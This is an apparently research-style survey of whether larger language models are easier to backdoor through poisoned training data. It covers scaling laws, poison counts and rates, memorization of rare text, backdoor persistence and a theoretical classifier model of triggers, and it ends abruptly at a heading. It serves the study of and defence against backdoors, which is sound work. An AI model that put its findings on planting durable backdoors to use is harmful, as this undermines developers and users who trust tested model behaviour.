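# Sample efficiency of larger language models and whether it makes them easier to backdoor

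## Backdoors, sample efficiency and the three claims to be tested

A backdoor in a language model is a rule, learned in training, that produces an unwanted behaviour when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input and leaves behaviour normal otherwise. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web, so anyone who can publish on the web can try to get harmful examples into the training data. Security researchers call this data poisoning. It can produce backdoors, which are hard to find because the model behaves normally for a tester who does not know the trigger.

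Larger language models are generally more sample efficient than smaller ones, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of performance. They may therefore also learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples, and perhaps keep it longer. Experiments can settle this, but people use the phrase "larger models are easier to backdoor" for several different claims and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

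### A running example

A harmless example of a backdoor is a model that writes English as usual but switches to German whenever a certain phrase appears in the text. The phrase is the trigger, and a poisoned document is one in which German follows the phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of backdoor in some of its experiments, partly because it shows up in a model that has only learned to continue text.

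The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in the training data. The poisoning rate is their share of all training data, usually measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Suppose someone plants 200 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each. The poisoning rate is 0.001 percent in a training set of 20 billion tokens and 0.0001 percent in a set of 200 billion, although the poison count is 200 in both. Much of the disagreement about scale arises because some experimenters hold the poison count fixed and others hold the poisoning rate fixed.

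The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the unwanted behaviour appears. In this case, it is the share of texts containing the trigger phrase that the model continues in German. The rate depends on whether attempts are counted singly or in groups. If a model switches language on 30 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 97 percent of the time. Souly and colleagues count each generation separately. They also report clean accuracy, the share of generations without the trigger in which the model does not switch, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share when the input contains a similar-looking but different phrase. An ASR is hard to interpret without these two measures, because a model that always wrote German would score 100 percent.

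Poisoned text can enter at more than one stage of training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on judgements of which response is better, and reinforcement learning on rewards. Fine-tuning, in a looser sense, is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A backdoor's persistence is how much of its effect remains after further training on clean data.

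### What "sample-efficient" means

Sample efficiency is how few training examples a model needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. Comparing two models therefore requires fixing the task, the performance measure, the level to reach and the training procedure. Differences are easiest to read as ratios. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates how much data a standard training recipe would need to match the best result of another recipe. At 200 million tokens, a recipe with added regularization, which limits overfitting, was 2.29 times as data-efficient as the standard one. Sample efficiency therefore depends on the training recipe as well as on model size.

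For language models, the usual measure is loss, where lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions.

The claim that larger models are more sample-efficient goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computing power. When data was plentiful, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Large models also reached the same loss as small ones in fewer training steps and with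 fewer data points, a result that later work on poisoning cites.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing power should spend most of it on larger models and rather little on more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The resulting rule of thumb is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, and training along that line has the name compute-optimal training, or "Chinchilla-optimal", after the 70-billion-parameter model with which they tested it. They summarized their runs in a formula:

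$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is not fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the loss added by its limited training data.

The form of this equation has held up better than its original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the constants fitted them badly, because the original paper had rounded them too coarsely and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected fit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi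 and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the models' parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2 percent, but that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter held whichever count they used.

### How many tokens two models need

With the constants in hand one can ask how much less data a larger model needs. Take a target loss of 2.5, and compare a model of 1 billion parameters with one of 10 billion. Solving the formula for $D$ gives

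$$D = \left(\frac{B}{2.5 - E - A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Subtracting $E$ from 2.5 leaves 0.683 for the two penalties together. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the size penalty is 0.357, so the data penalty can be at most 0.326, which takes about 25.5 billion tokens. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the size penalty is 0.160, so the data penalty can be as large as 0.522, which takes about 7.0 billion tokens.

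| Constants | Tokens at 1 billion parameters | Tokens at 10 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 35.6 billion | 10.1 billion | 3.5 |
| The same, before rounding | 25.2 billion | 7.1 billion | 3.6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 25.5 billion | 7.0 billion | 3.6 |

Rounding alone changes the token counts by about 40 percent but barely changes the ratio between them. To reach this target, a model ten times larger needs between a quarter and a third as much data.

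Increasing model size reduces the data needed only up to a point. With the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model would need about 3.4 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.5. A model with fewer than about 155 million parameters would never reach that loss, however many tokens it was trained on, because its limit is capacity rather than sample efficiency.

The ratio of 3.6 is also less certain than it looks in the table. The formula is least accurate when the number of tokens per parameter is far from 20, and the 10-billion-parameter model in the example sees only 0.7. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to two large grids of training runs and found errors of several percent in the loss where model size and data were most out of balance. It traces the errors to the assumption that the two penalties add, and removes most of them by raising the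 sum to a fitted power. An error of 3 percent in a loss of 2.5 would put the 10-billion-parameter model's requirement anywhere from about 4.9 to 10.7 billion tokens, and the ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3.

Extrapolating beyond the training data is even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for alternative constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the alternatives' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. This ambiguity matters less for the example above, which stays within the range of model sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but it matters a great deal when applying the ratio to a trillion-parameter model.

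### From average loss to one rare rule

Even if the factor of 3.6 is right, the 10-billion model would not necessarily learn the German backdoor from 3.6 times fewer poisoned documents, or from fewer at all.

The formula concerns average loss over all text, which a backdoor barely changes. In the example with 200 poisoned documents among 20 billion tokens, one token in 100,000 is poisoned. If learning the backdoor lowered the loss on each poisoned token by 5, an enormous improvement, the average over the training set would fall by only 0.00005. The loss on ordinary held-out text, where the trigger never occurs, would not change, so a model with the backdoor and one without it could both have a loss of exactly 2.5.

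A model can learn individual things abruptly even while its average loss declines smoothly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, through more than 100 pretraining runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then stayed on a lower plateau. The smooth power law came from adding up very many such drops at different times. The average loss therefore gives little information about when a model will learn a particular thing, such as a backdoor.

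In the worked example, the larger model reached a loss of 2.5 sooner because its smaller size penalty left more room for a data penalty. The formula's data term is the same for both models, so if a 1-billion and a 10-billion model have read equally many tokens, another billion lowers their loss by exactly the same amount. But the backdoor hypothesis seems to require that larger models learn more from each example. Videau and colleagues do find in their measurements that extra data helps larger models slightly more. Their estimate of the slope implies that the benefit of an additional token grows by about 17 percent when the model becomes ten times larger, which is a much weaker basis for the hypothesis than a factor of 3.6.

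None of this rules out that larger models learn rare rules from fewer examples. Their advantage on a rare rule could be larger or smaller than their advantage on average loss, or absent because the rule is so easy that every model learns it at once. There is some reason to take a larger advantage seriously. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks at controlled frequencies into the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. They propose that in a small model, updates from common text overwrite what the model has just learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. They explicitly distinguish this from sample efficiency, since on their account a small model can fail at a rare task even with unlimited data. Their tasks also required the model to generalize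 to unseen cases, which is more than learning a fixed phrase requires. Research on how models memorize rare text is closer to the case of a backdoor and is a better starting point than the scaling formula.

### The hypothesis in the poisoning literature

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that larger models learn harmful or undesirable behaviour from poisoned datasets more quickly than smaller ones. Their fine-tuning experiments generally support this, though less clearly for the one dataset with a trigger. They call sample efficiency "one possible explanation" and suggest another, that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. Learning a harmless behaviour, such as switching to German, doesn't require overcoming safety training, so if larger models had the same speed advantage there, it would count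 against the second explanation. Bowen and colleagues suggest a similar test, comparing the trend for harmful behaviour with the trend for benign behaviour.

Souly and colleagues begin by noting that a larger model reads more clean text in compute-optimal training, which could dilute the poison, but is also more sample-efficient, which could make up for the dilution. Previous pretraining experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model is an implausible amount of text. Souly and colleagues instead tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, and found that 250 were enough at every model size they trained.

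These are different hypotheses. Let $m(N,D)$ be the smallest poison count needed to reach a chosen attack success rate, say 90 percent on single attempts, in a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens of clean data.

### Fewer examples when clean data is held fixed

The fixed-data claim is that $m$ falls as $N$ rises while $D$ stays fixed. This is sample efficiency in the strict sense, applied to a backdoor. Testing it requires models of several sizes, preferably from one family, trained with the same procedure on the same clean data and poisoned examples. The experimenter varies the number of poisoned examples to find where each model crosses the threshold. Fine-tuning suits this test well because the datasets are small. Bowen and colleagues gave every model 5,000 examples, of which between 0 and 2 percent were poisoned, so models of different sizes saw the same number of poisoned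 examples at each poisoning rate.

A weaker version of the test compares the ASR of larger and smaller models at a single poison count. It can show whether larger models are easier to backdoor, but not how many fewer poisoned examples they need. If every model is already at 100 percent, it can't show either.

Even a clean result needs careful interpretation, because a small model that cannot write German will fail the running example no matter how many poisoned examples it sees. An experimenter can check for this by training the small model on plenty of poisoned examples and seeing whether it ever learns the rule.

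### A constant count when size and data grow together

The constant-count claim is that $m$ stays about the same when $N$ and $D$ rise together, for instance with $D = 20N$. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more data for larger models but the same number of poisoned documents for each.

If the claim holds, it matters in practice whatever the cause. When the corpus grows tenfold and the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same, the fraction of the corpus an attacker must poison falls to a tenth of what it was, and the attacker has more places to put those documents. In that sense, larger models become easier to backdoor. But each poisoned document is no more effective than before, and the fixed-data claim may still be false.

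As an illustration, assume (without fitting it to data) that the number of poisoned documents needed is $m = cN^{-a}D^{b}$, where $a$ measures how much size helps the backdoor and $b$ how much clean data hinders it. Along the line $D = 20N$, this number grows as $N^{b-a}$. It is constant whenever $a = b$, either because size helps the backdoor and dilution cancels the benefit, or because both exponents are zero and neither has any effect. The fixed-data claim is true only in the first case. The fixed-data claim also doesn't imply a constant poison count along the line. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, a tenfold larger model needs 37 percent fewer poisoned documents on the same data, but twice as many if the data also grows tenfold.

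Souly and colleagues similarly note that their result implies that size helps the attack, provided that additional clean data hinders it at least a little. Separating the effects of size and clean data requires training runs off the compute-optimal line, some that vary the amount of clean data at a fixed model size and others that vary model size with a fixed amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest models on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of data, which gives some information about $b$.

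Even if the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor is constant across models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, it may differ between models trained at very different ratios. Developers often train small models far past that ratio because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

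### Greater persistence

The persistence claim is that further clean training removes backdoors less completely from larger models. It concerns what happens after the model has learned the rule, so it does not involve $m$. Bowen and colleagues combine it with the fixed-data claim when they warn that backdoors may become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. For the claim about removal, they rely on earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who inserted backdoors into models of different sizes and then gave those models safety training.

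Testing whether larger models hold backdoors longer means taking backdoored models of several sizes with about the same ASR, giving each the same further training on clean data, and measuring the ASR again. Matching the models at the start is hard because ASR cannot exceed 100 percent, so two models may both reach that limit even though one has learned the rule far more firmly. Souly and colleagues saw this problem in models of a single size, 6.9 billion parameters. They mixed the poison into the training data in three different ways, each of which brought the ASR to nearly 100 percent, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds under clean training. If the ASR after insertion does not predict persistence at one size, then a low or constant poison count cannot establish that larger models hold backdoors longer.

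Testing a model from poisoned pretraining through to the finished assistant comes closest to the real risk, but it doesn't test the claims separately. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, put them through clean post-training, and found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with size. A higher final ASR could mean that the larger model learned the backdoor better in pretraining, or that post-training removed less of it. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the ASR both before and after post-training. The researchers also set the poison as a fraction of the data, so the larger and smaller models trained on the same number of poisoned documents only if they trained on the same amount of text.

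## How model size affects the learning of rarely seen text

Language models sometimes learn a book passage, a phone number or an obscure fact from a handful of appearances in the training data. Researchers have studied this mostly because of concerns about privacy, copyright and leaked test questions rather than backdoors. Larger models memorize rare text better by nearly every measure, but how much better depends a lot on whether memorizing means predicting the next token correctly, reciting hundreds of tokens verbatim or answering a question about a fact.

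### Memorization studies of 2022 and 2023

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many passes through the training data each needed to memorize a given share of it. A token counted as memorized if the model ranked it as the most likely continuation of the preceding text. On a dataset of 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90 percent, even when all the models used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. At a threshold of 40 percent, however, size made almost no difference. When the models instead learned to fill in hidden words, the smaller ones were faster up to a threshold of 60 or 70 percent, so the advantage of larger models was in memorizing the harder part of the data.

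To measure forgetting, the same team also trained a model once on a batch of new text, resumed normal training and tracked how many of the batch's tokens it still predicted correctly. Accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. The team concluded that larger models forget less, but this measure alone can't establish that. A larger model also predicts more tokens correctly in text it was never trained on, so its accuracy would level off higher even if it had forgotten the batch completely. In the 125-million-parameter model, repeating the batch raised the final accuracy by only about a percentage point, which suggests that most of that accuracy came from general prediction ability rather than memory of the batch.

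In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test. They prompted models with the beginning of a training text and counted it as memorized only if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. In the GPT-Neo family (125 million to 6 billion parameters), a tenfold increase in size raised the share of texts memorized by 19 percentage points. To check that the larger models weren't just guessing better, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent correctly, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The share of texts memorized also rose with the logarithm of the number of times a text appeared in the training data, and the models rarely memorized text that appeared only once.

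The figure of 19 points comes from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text. In a random sample of long sequences, the share rose only from 4 percent in the smallest model to 7 percent in the largest. Training data can also matter more than size. Carlini and colleagues found that a 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family, trained on a partly different corpus with duplicates removed, had memorized a smaller share of the test texts than the smallest GPT-Neo model.

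Developers would like to use a cheap trial run to predict what a large model will memorize. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) examined this with Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. It counted a sequence as memorized if a model, prompted with 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6 percent of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model had memorized, but these made up only 19.7 percent of its own total. The two percentages imply that the larger model memorized about 4.9 times as many sequences, with 171 times as many parameters. Even the 1-billion-parameter model did not memorize almost half of what the largest one did. If backdoors follow the same pattern, one that appears in a small trial model will probably appear in the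 large model too, but its absence from the small model is only weak evidence that the large model will not have it.

### Counting exposures at different sizes

More recent experiments insert chosen texts into the pretraining data with a known number of exposures (appearances in the data). In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens. The data included groups of 500 book passages, and the passages in each group appeared a set number of times, from 1 to 128. The smallest model needed about 64 exposures to recall a substantial part of a 500-token continuation verbatim, while the middle one needed about 32 and the largest about 16.

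The table shows the longest continuation that each model reproduced perfectly from a 50-token prompt. The number in parentheses is how many of the 500 passages it reproduced at that length.

| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
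| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

Because the clean data was the same for all three models, these thresholds give a rough value for the exponent $a$ in the illustrative formula $m = cN^{-a}D^{b}$, if $m$ counts exposures to a passage instead of poisoned documents. The required exposures fall fourfold as model size increases eightfold, so $a \approx 0.67$, and a tenfold larger model would need about 4.6 times fewer exposures. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters gives about four exposures, while Xu and colleagues suggest two or three.

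The exponent $a$ is very uncertain. The tests used only powers of two, so each threshold could be too high by almost a factor of two, and $a$ could lie anywhere between about a third and one. The 8-billion-parameter model also had ten times the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training), a lower learning rate and a shorter warm-up. Perfect recall jumps in the 8-billion column, so these differences, and not only size, may have contributed to the jump.

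In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied model size and clean data separately. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens, inserting the same passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. When trained on 500 billion tokens, the larger model memorized more from the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. With five times as much clean data, the same number of copies produced weaker memorization on nearly all tasks. So for memorized text, both $a$ (the help from size) and $b$ (the hindrance from clean data) are positive.

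The threshold also depends on how memorization is measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues could detect memorization of Wikipedia passages from the loss after 4 copies, but from exact recitation only after 16. This gap is as large as the one Xu and colleagues found between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter produced more memorization than spreading them throughout. These results conflict with an earlier finding, which Biderman and colleagues relied on, that a sequence's position in the training data does not affect whether Pythia memorizes it. A likely reason is that naturally repeated text keeps reappearing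 until the end of training, while Wei and colleagues stopped showing the inserted text after the first quarter.

It is harder to count how often a fact appears in natural text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), for example, counts a fact whenever its subject and object appear in the same sentence, which includes sentences that don't state the fact. Inserting fictional facts into the training text avoids this problem. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned such facts slowly. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

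That experiment used a single model size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five models of 160 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the same mainly Romanian data. Accuracy on a factual quiz was 51.6 percent at 1.5 billion parameters and 65.0 percent at 6 billion. Across the five models, accuracy rose by about 19.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The closeness to the 19 points from Carlini and colleagues is a coincidence, since both figures depend on the mix of questions or texts in the test. The quiz also doesn't measure how many times a model had to see each fact to learn it.

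### Why larger models need fewer exposures

One possible explanation is that a larger model gains more from each training step that includes the text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this by resuming the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserting descriptions of fictional entities. After each insertion, they measured how much the log probability of the correct words rose. The rise was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model whether they inserted a description once, repeated it ten times or paraphrased it each time. The probability partly fell back between insertions, so the models learned a fact by accumulating the gains that remained.

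Results in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) contradict the claim by Tirumala and colleagues that larger models memorize faster, although they support the claim that larger models forget less. Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, splitting the change in a text's loss into the effect of training on that text and the effect of everything else. The experiment by Chang and colleagues tests speed more directly, because Eichin and colleagues only simulated single updates at saved checkpoints, without the optimizer's momentum (the part of each update carried over from earlier ones). They also compared different texts at different model sizes, since they chose each model's memorized texts from those it had memorized by the end of training.

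A second explanation is that a larger model already has internal features for both the trigger and the behaviour, so training only has to link them. In the running example, a model that already recognizes the phrase and writes fluent German only has to learn to write German when the phrase appears. If this were the main reason, more pretraining should also speed up learning, because it builds such features too. Chang and colleagues found no such improvement across checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Keeping the learning rate constant didn't change this.

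*Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) reports the opposite for the older models BERT and GPT-2, which memorized new facts faster and better after longer pretraining. Both results could be right if the useful features form early and later training adds little. The work of Chang and colleagues gives this some support, since their 1-billion-parameter model learned erratically at its earliest checkpoint and their 7-billion-parameter model did not. *Pythia* (2023) also found a delayed effect of exposure. Accuracy on certain tasks did not begin to track how often the relevant terms appeared in the data until after 45 percent of training, and then mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

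Chang and colleagues used fictional facts about subjects such as an invented government of Mars. A model has no ready-made feature for that government, but it may well have one for writing in German. Their result therefore counts against this explanation more strongly for new facts than for a backdoor that switches language.

The third explanation, that larger models lose less of a rare association between exposures, has the most evidence. It's easy to confuse with a shortage of storage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated storage capacity by training models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and adding data until memorization stopped growing. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across models of different sizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and found only about 0.8 bits per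 parameter, but capacity again grew roughly linearly with model size.

Even a very small model has room to store a trigger. Specifying a ten-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes at most about 156 bits, and a model with a million parameters can store at least several hundred thousand bits. But the model must use the same limited capacity for what it learns from the rest of its training data, which can be much larger than the model itself. Morris and colleagues cite a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

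Huang and colleagues measured this competition in their experiment with artificial tasks. For the neurons most involved in one task, they compared the direction in which ordinary text changed the parameters with the direction that would improve performance on the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the two (zero when they are unrelated) averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly zero and varied by 0.02. The models also learned less when groups of task examples were spaced further apart, even though the total number of examples stayed the same. Longer gaps between copies may therefore explain some of the dilution that Wei and colleagues observed, since five times as much clean text also spreads the copies five times further apart.

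Eichin and colleagues reached a compatible result using a different method. The forgetting caused by other training text and by weight decay became weaker as models grew. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the rest of the training data steadily counteracted the memorization of texts that appeared more than five times, but on average had almost no effect on memorized texts that appeared five times or fewer. This second group includes only the rare texts that the model did memorize, so it may not represent rare texts in general. Still, the result suggests that some rare associations use parameters that ordinary text hardly disturbs. The association between a backdoor's trigger and its behavior could be one of them if the trigger is an unusual string. If so, further training would overwrite little of it even in a small model, and larger models would have less of an advantage.

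### From reciting a text to applying a rule

A model can recite a passage without learning anything that applies elsewhere, but a backdoor requires some generalization because it has to work when the trigger appears in new text. Size seems to help with this, since the larger models in Huang and colleagues' experiment could apply the rules of rare tasks to unseen cases. The interference and the effect of spacing appeared in a task with a rule, so these findings are more likely to carry over to backdoors than findings specific to recitation.

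The exposure counts for recitation apply less well to backdoors. Xu and colleagues found that verbatim recall dropped sharply when the prompt started slightly after the beginning of a passage. With prompts starting 64 or 128 tokens in, the 3-billion-parameter model recalled slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter model. Their threshold of 16 exposures for the larger model therefore describes recall under favourable conditions, whereas a backdoor trigger can appear anywhere in the input.

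A model may also memorize examples without learning a general skill. Wei and colleagues saw accuracy on some test questions rise after those questions appeared once in the training data, but performance on unseen questions from the same tests barely improved and sometimes fell. On one reasoning test, the models did worse on memorized questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. This failure to generalize matters less for a simple trigger than for a reasoning test, because a model can learn to switch language after a fixed phrase without any new skill. It matters more for a backdoor whose trigger is a topic or whose behaviour is new to the model.

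Repeating a trigger in varied contexts also differs from duplicating a document. Chang and colleagues measured recall of both the original wording and a paraphrase. The models gained more on the original wording than on the paraphrase when the inserted descriptions were exact copies, but this gap almost disappeared when the description was paraphrased each time. Exact copies produced larger gains at first but were forgotten faster, so both methods ended at a similar level. Wei and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases of a biography was better at giving personal details from the name alone than one trained on exact copies.

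*Facts in Stats* (2025) found that adding layers did not make up for a lack of variety in the training data. Models with 1, 4 and 10 layers all failed to recall facts in new kinds of text when they had been trained on those facts in too few contexts. The deeper models learned faster only when the data was varied enough. Poisoned documents that surround the same phrase with different text supply this variety, so an estimate based on duplicated passages could overstate how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

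A trigger rule also contains much less information than a long passage. At a loss of 2.5 per token, a model must store about 1,800 bits to recite a 500-token passage, more than ten times the upper estimate for a ten-token trigger. Tirumala and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect at their lowest memorization threshold, where the models had to learn only the easier part of the data. A simple trigger may be similarly easy to learn, so larger models would have little advantage even though they are much better at memorizing books.

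## What mathematical models of poisoning predict

Memorization experiments suggest that a trigger rule is easy to learn, but they don't show how the number of poisoned examples needed changes as the clean data grows. Several theorists have studied this question by replacing the language model with a learner simple enough to analyse exactly. They reach conflicting answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how strongly clean data constrains a model's behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger.

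### A classifier with one trainable feature

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger must be when only a small share of the training data carries it. Their model sorts points into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The clean points of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, centred on $\mu$ for the positive class and $-\mu$ for the negative. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the positive points, shifts each by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and changes its label to −1.

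| Group | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $\mu$ | +1 |
| Clean negative | $1/2$ | $-\mu$ | −1 |
| Poisoned | $\pi/2$ | $\mu + \alpha v$ | −1 |

The shift is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is its strength. $\pi$ is a share of one class, so the poisoning rate over the whole dataset is $\pi/2$. The ASR is the share of new positive points that the model labels negative after the same shift, with one attempt per point.

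Their classifier, which they call a quadratic neuron, gives each point $x$ a score:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + c + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u \cdot x)^2$$

The sign of the score is the predicted class. The first term is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$. The last term is the square of how far $x$ extends along a direction $u$, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. Training chooses $w$, $\beta$ and the constant $c$ to minimize the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label.

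The squared term lets the model represent two kinds of training. With frozen features, also called lazy training, a network's internal features stay as they were at the start, and training changes only how the network combines them. Seddik and Seddik represent this by dropping the squared term, which they justify by proving that a feature perpendicular to the trigger receives no weight and that a random one receives almost none when the data has many dimensions. With learned features, the network adapts its features to the data. They represent this by pointing $u$ at the trigger, with an adjustment for the shape of the clouds.

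### Why learned features need a weaker trigger

Suppose the points vary along the trigger direction with a standard deviation of 1, and this direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so a clean model doesn't use it. Least-squares training gives a feature a weight roughly equal to its covariance with the label divided by its variance.

With frozen features, the model can use only the plain distance along the trigger direction. That distance averages zero in the clean groups and $\alpha$ in the poisoned group, so its covariance with the label, and therefore its weight, is proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input has a distance of about $\alpha$, so multiplying weight by distance gives a shift towards the wrong class proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$.

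With learned features, the model can also use the square of the distance, which is about $\alpha^2$ in the poisoned group. The weight the model gives this feature is therefore proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. A triggered input also has a squared distance of about $\alpha^2$, so the feature shifts the model's output by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$.

A given ASR requires a push of a given size. Holding $\pi\alpha^2$ or $\pi\alpha^4$ constant gives the two laws:

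$$\alpha_{\text{frozen}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If the poisoned fraction is 100 times smaller, the trigger must be 10 times stronger with frozen features but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. The table applies the full formulas to a task on which the clean model is 93 percent accurate and the attacker wants an ASR of 90 percent. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the data along the trigger direction.

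| Poisoned fraction $\pi$ | Strength with frozen features | Strength with learned features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 251 | 19 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,507 | 60 | 42 |

These formulas hold in the limit of a small fraction and a strong trigger, so the top row is the least exact. In both regimes the ASR levels off at 98.5 percent for this task, however strong the trigger. The poison hardly affects accuracy on clean points, because to first order in $\pi$ the gain in accuracy on one class cancels the loss on the other.

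Pointing $u$ at the trigger by hand assumes that training would find the trigger. Seddik and Seddik tested this by training $u$ along with everything else, with 10 percent of the positive class poisoned. The learned direction reached 95 percent of the maximum overlap with a trigger of strength 4 and 64 percent with one of strength 16. Partial overlap is enough in their theory, because the fourth-root law applies once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 10 percent for a poisoned fraction $\pi$ of 1 in 10,000. They did not test whether training still finds the trigger at such a low fraction.

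### The checks on image data

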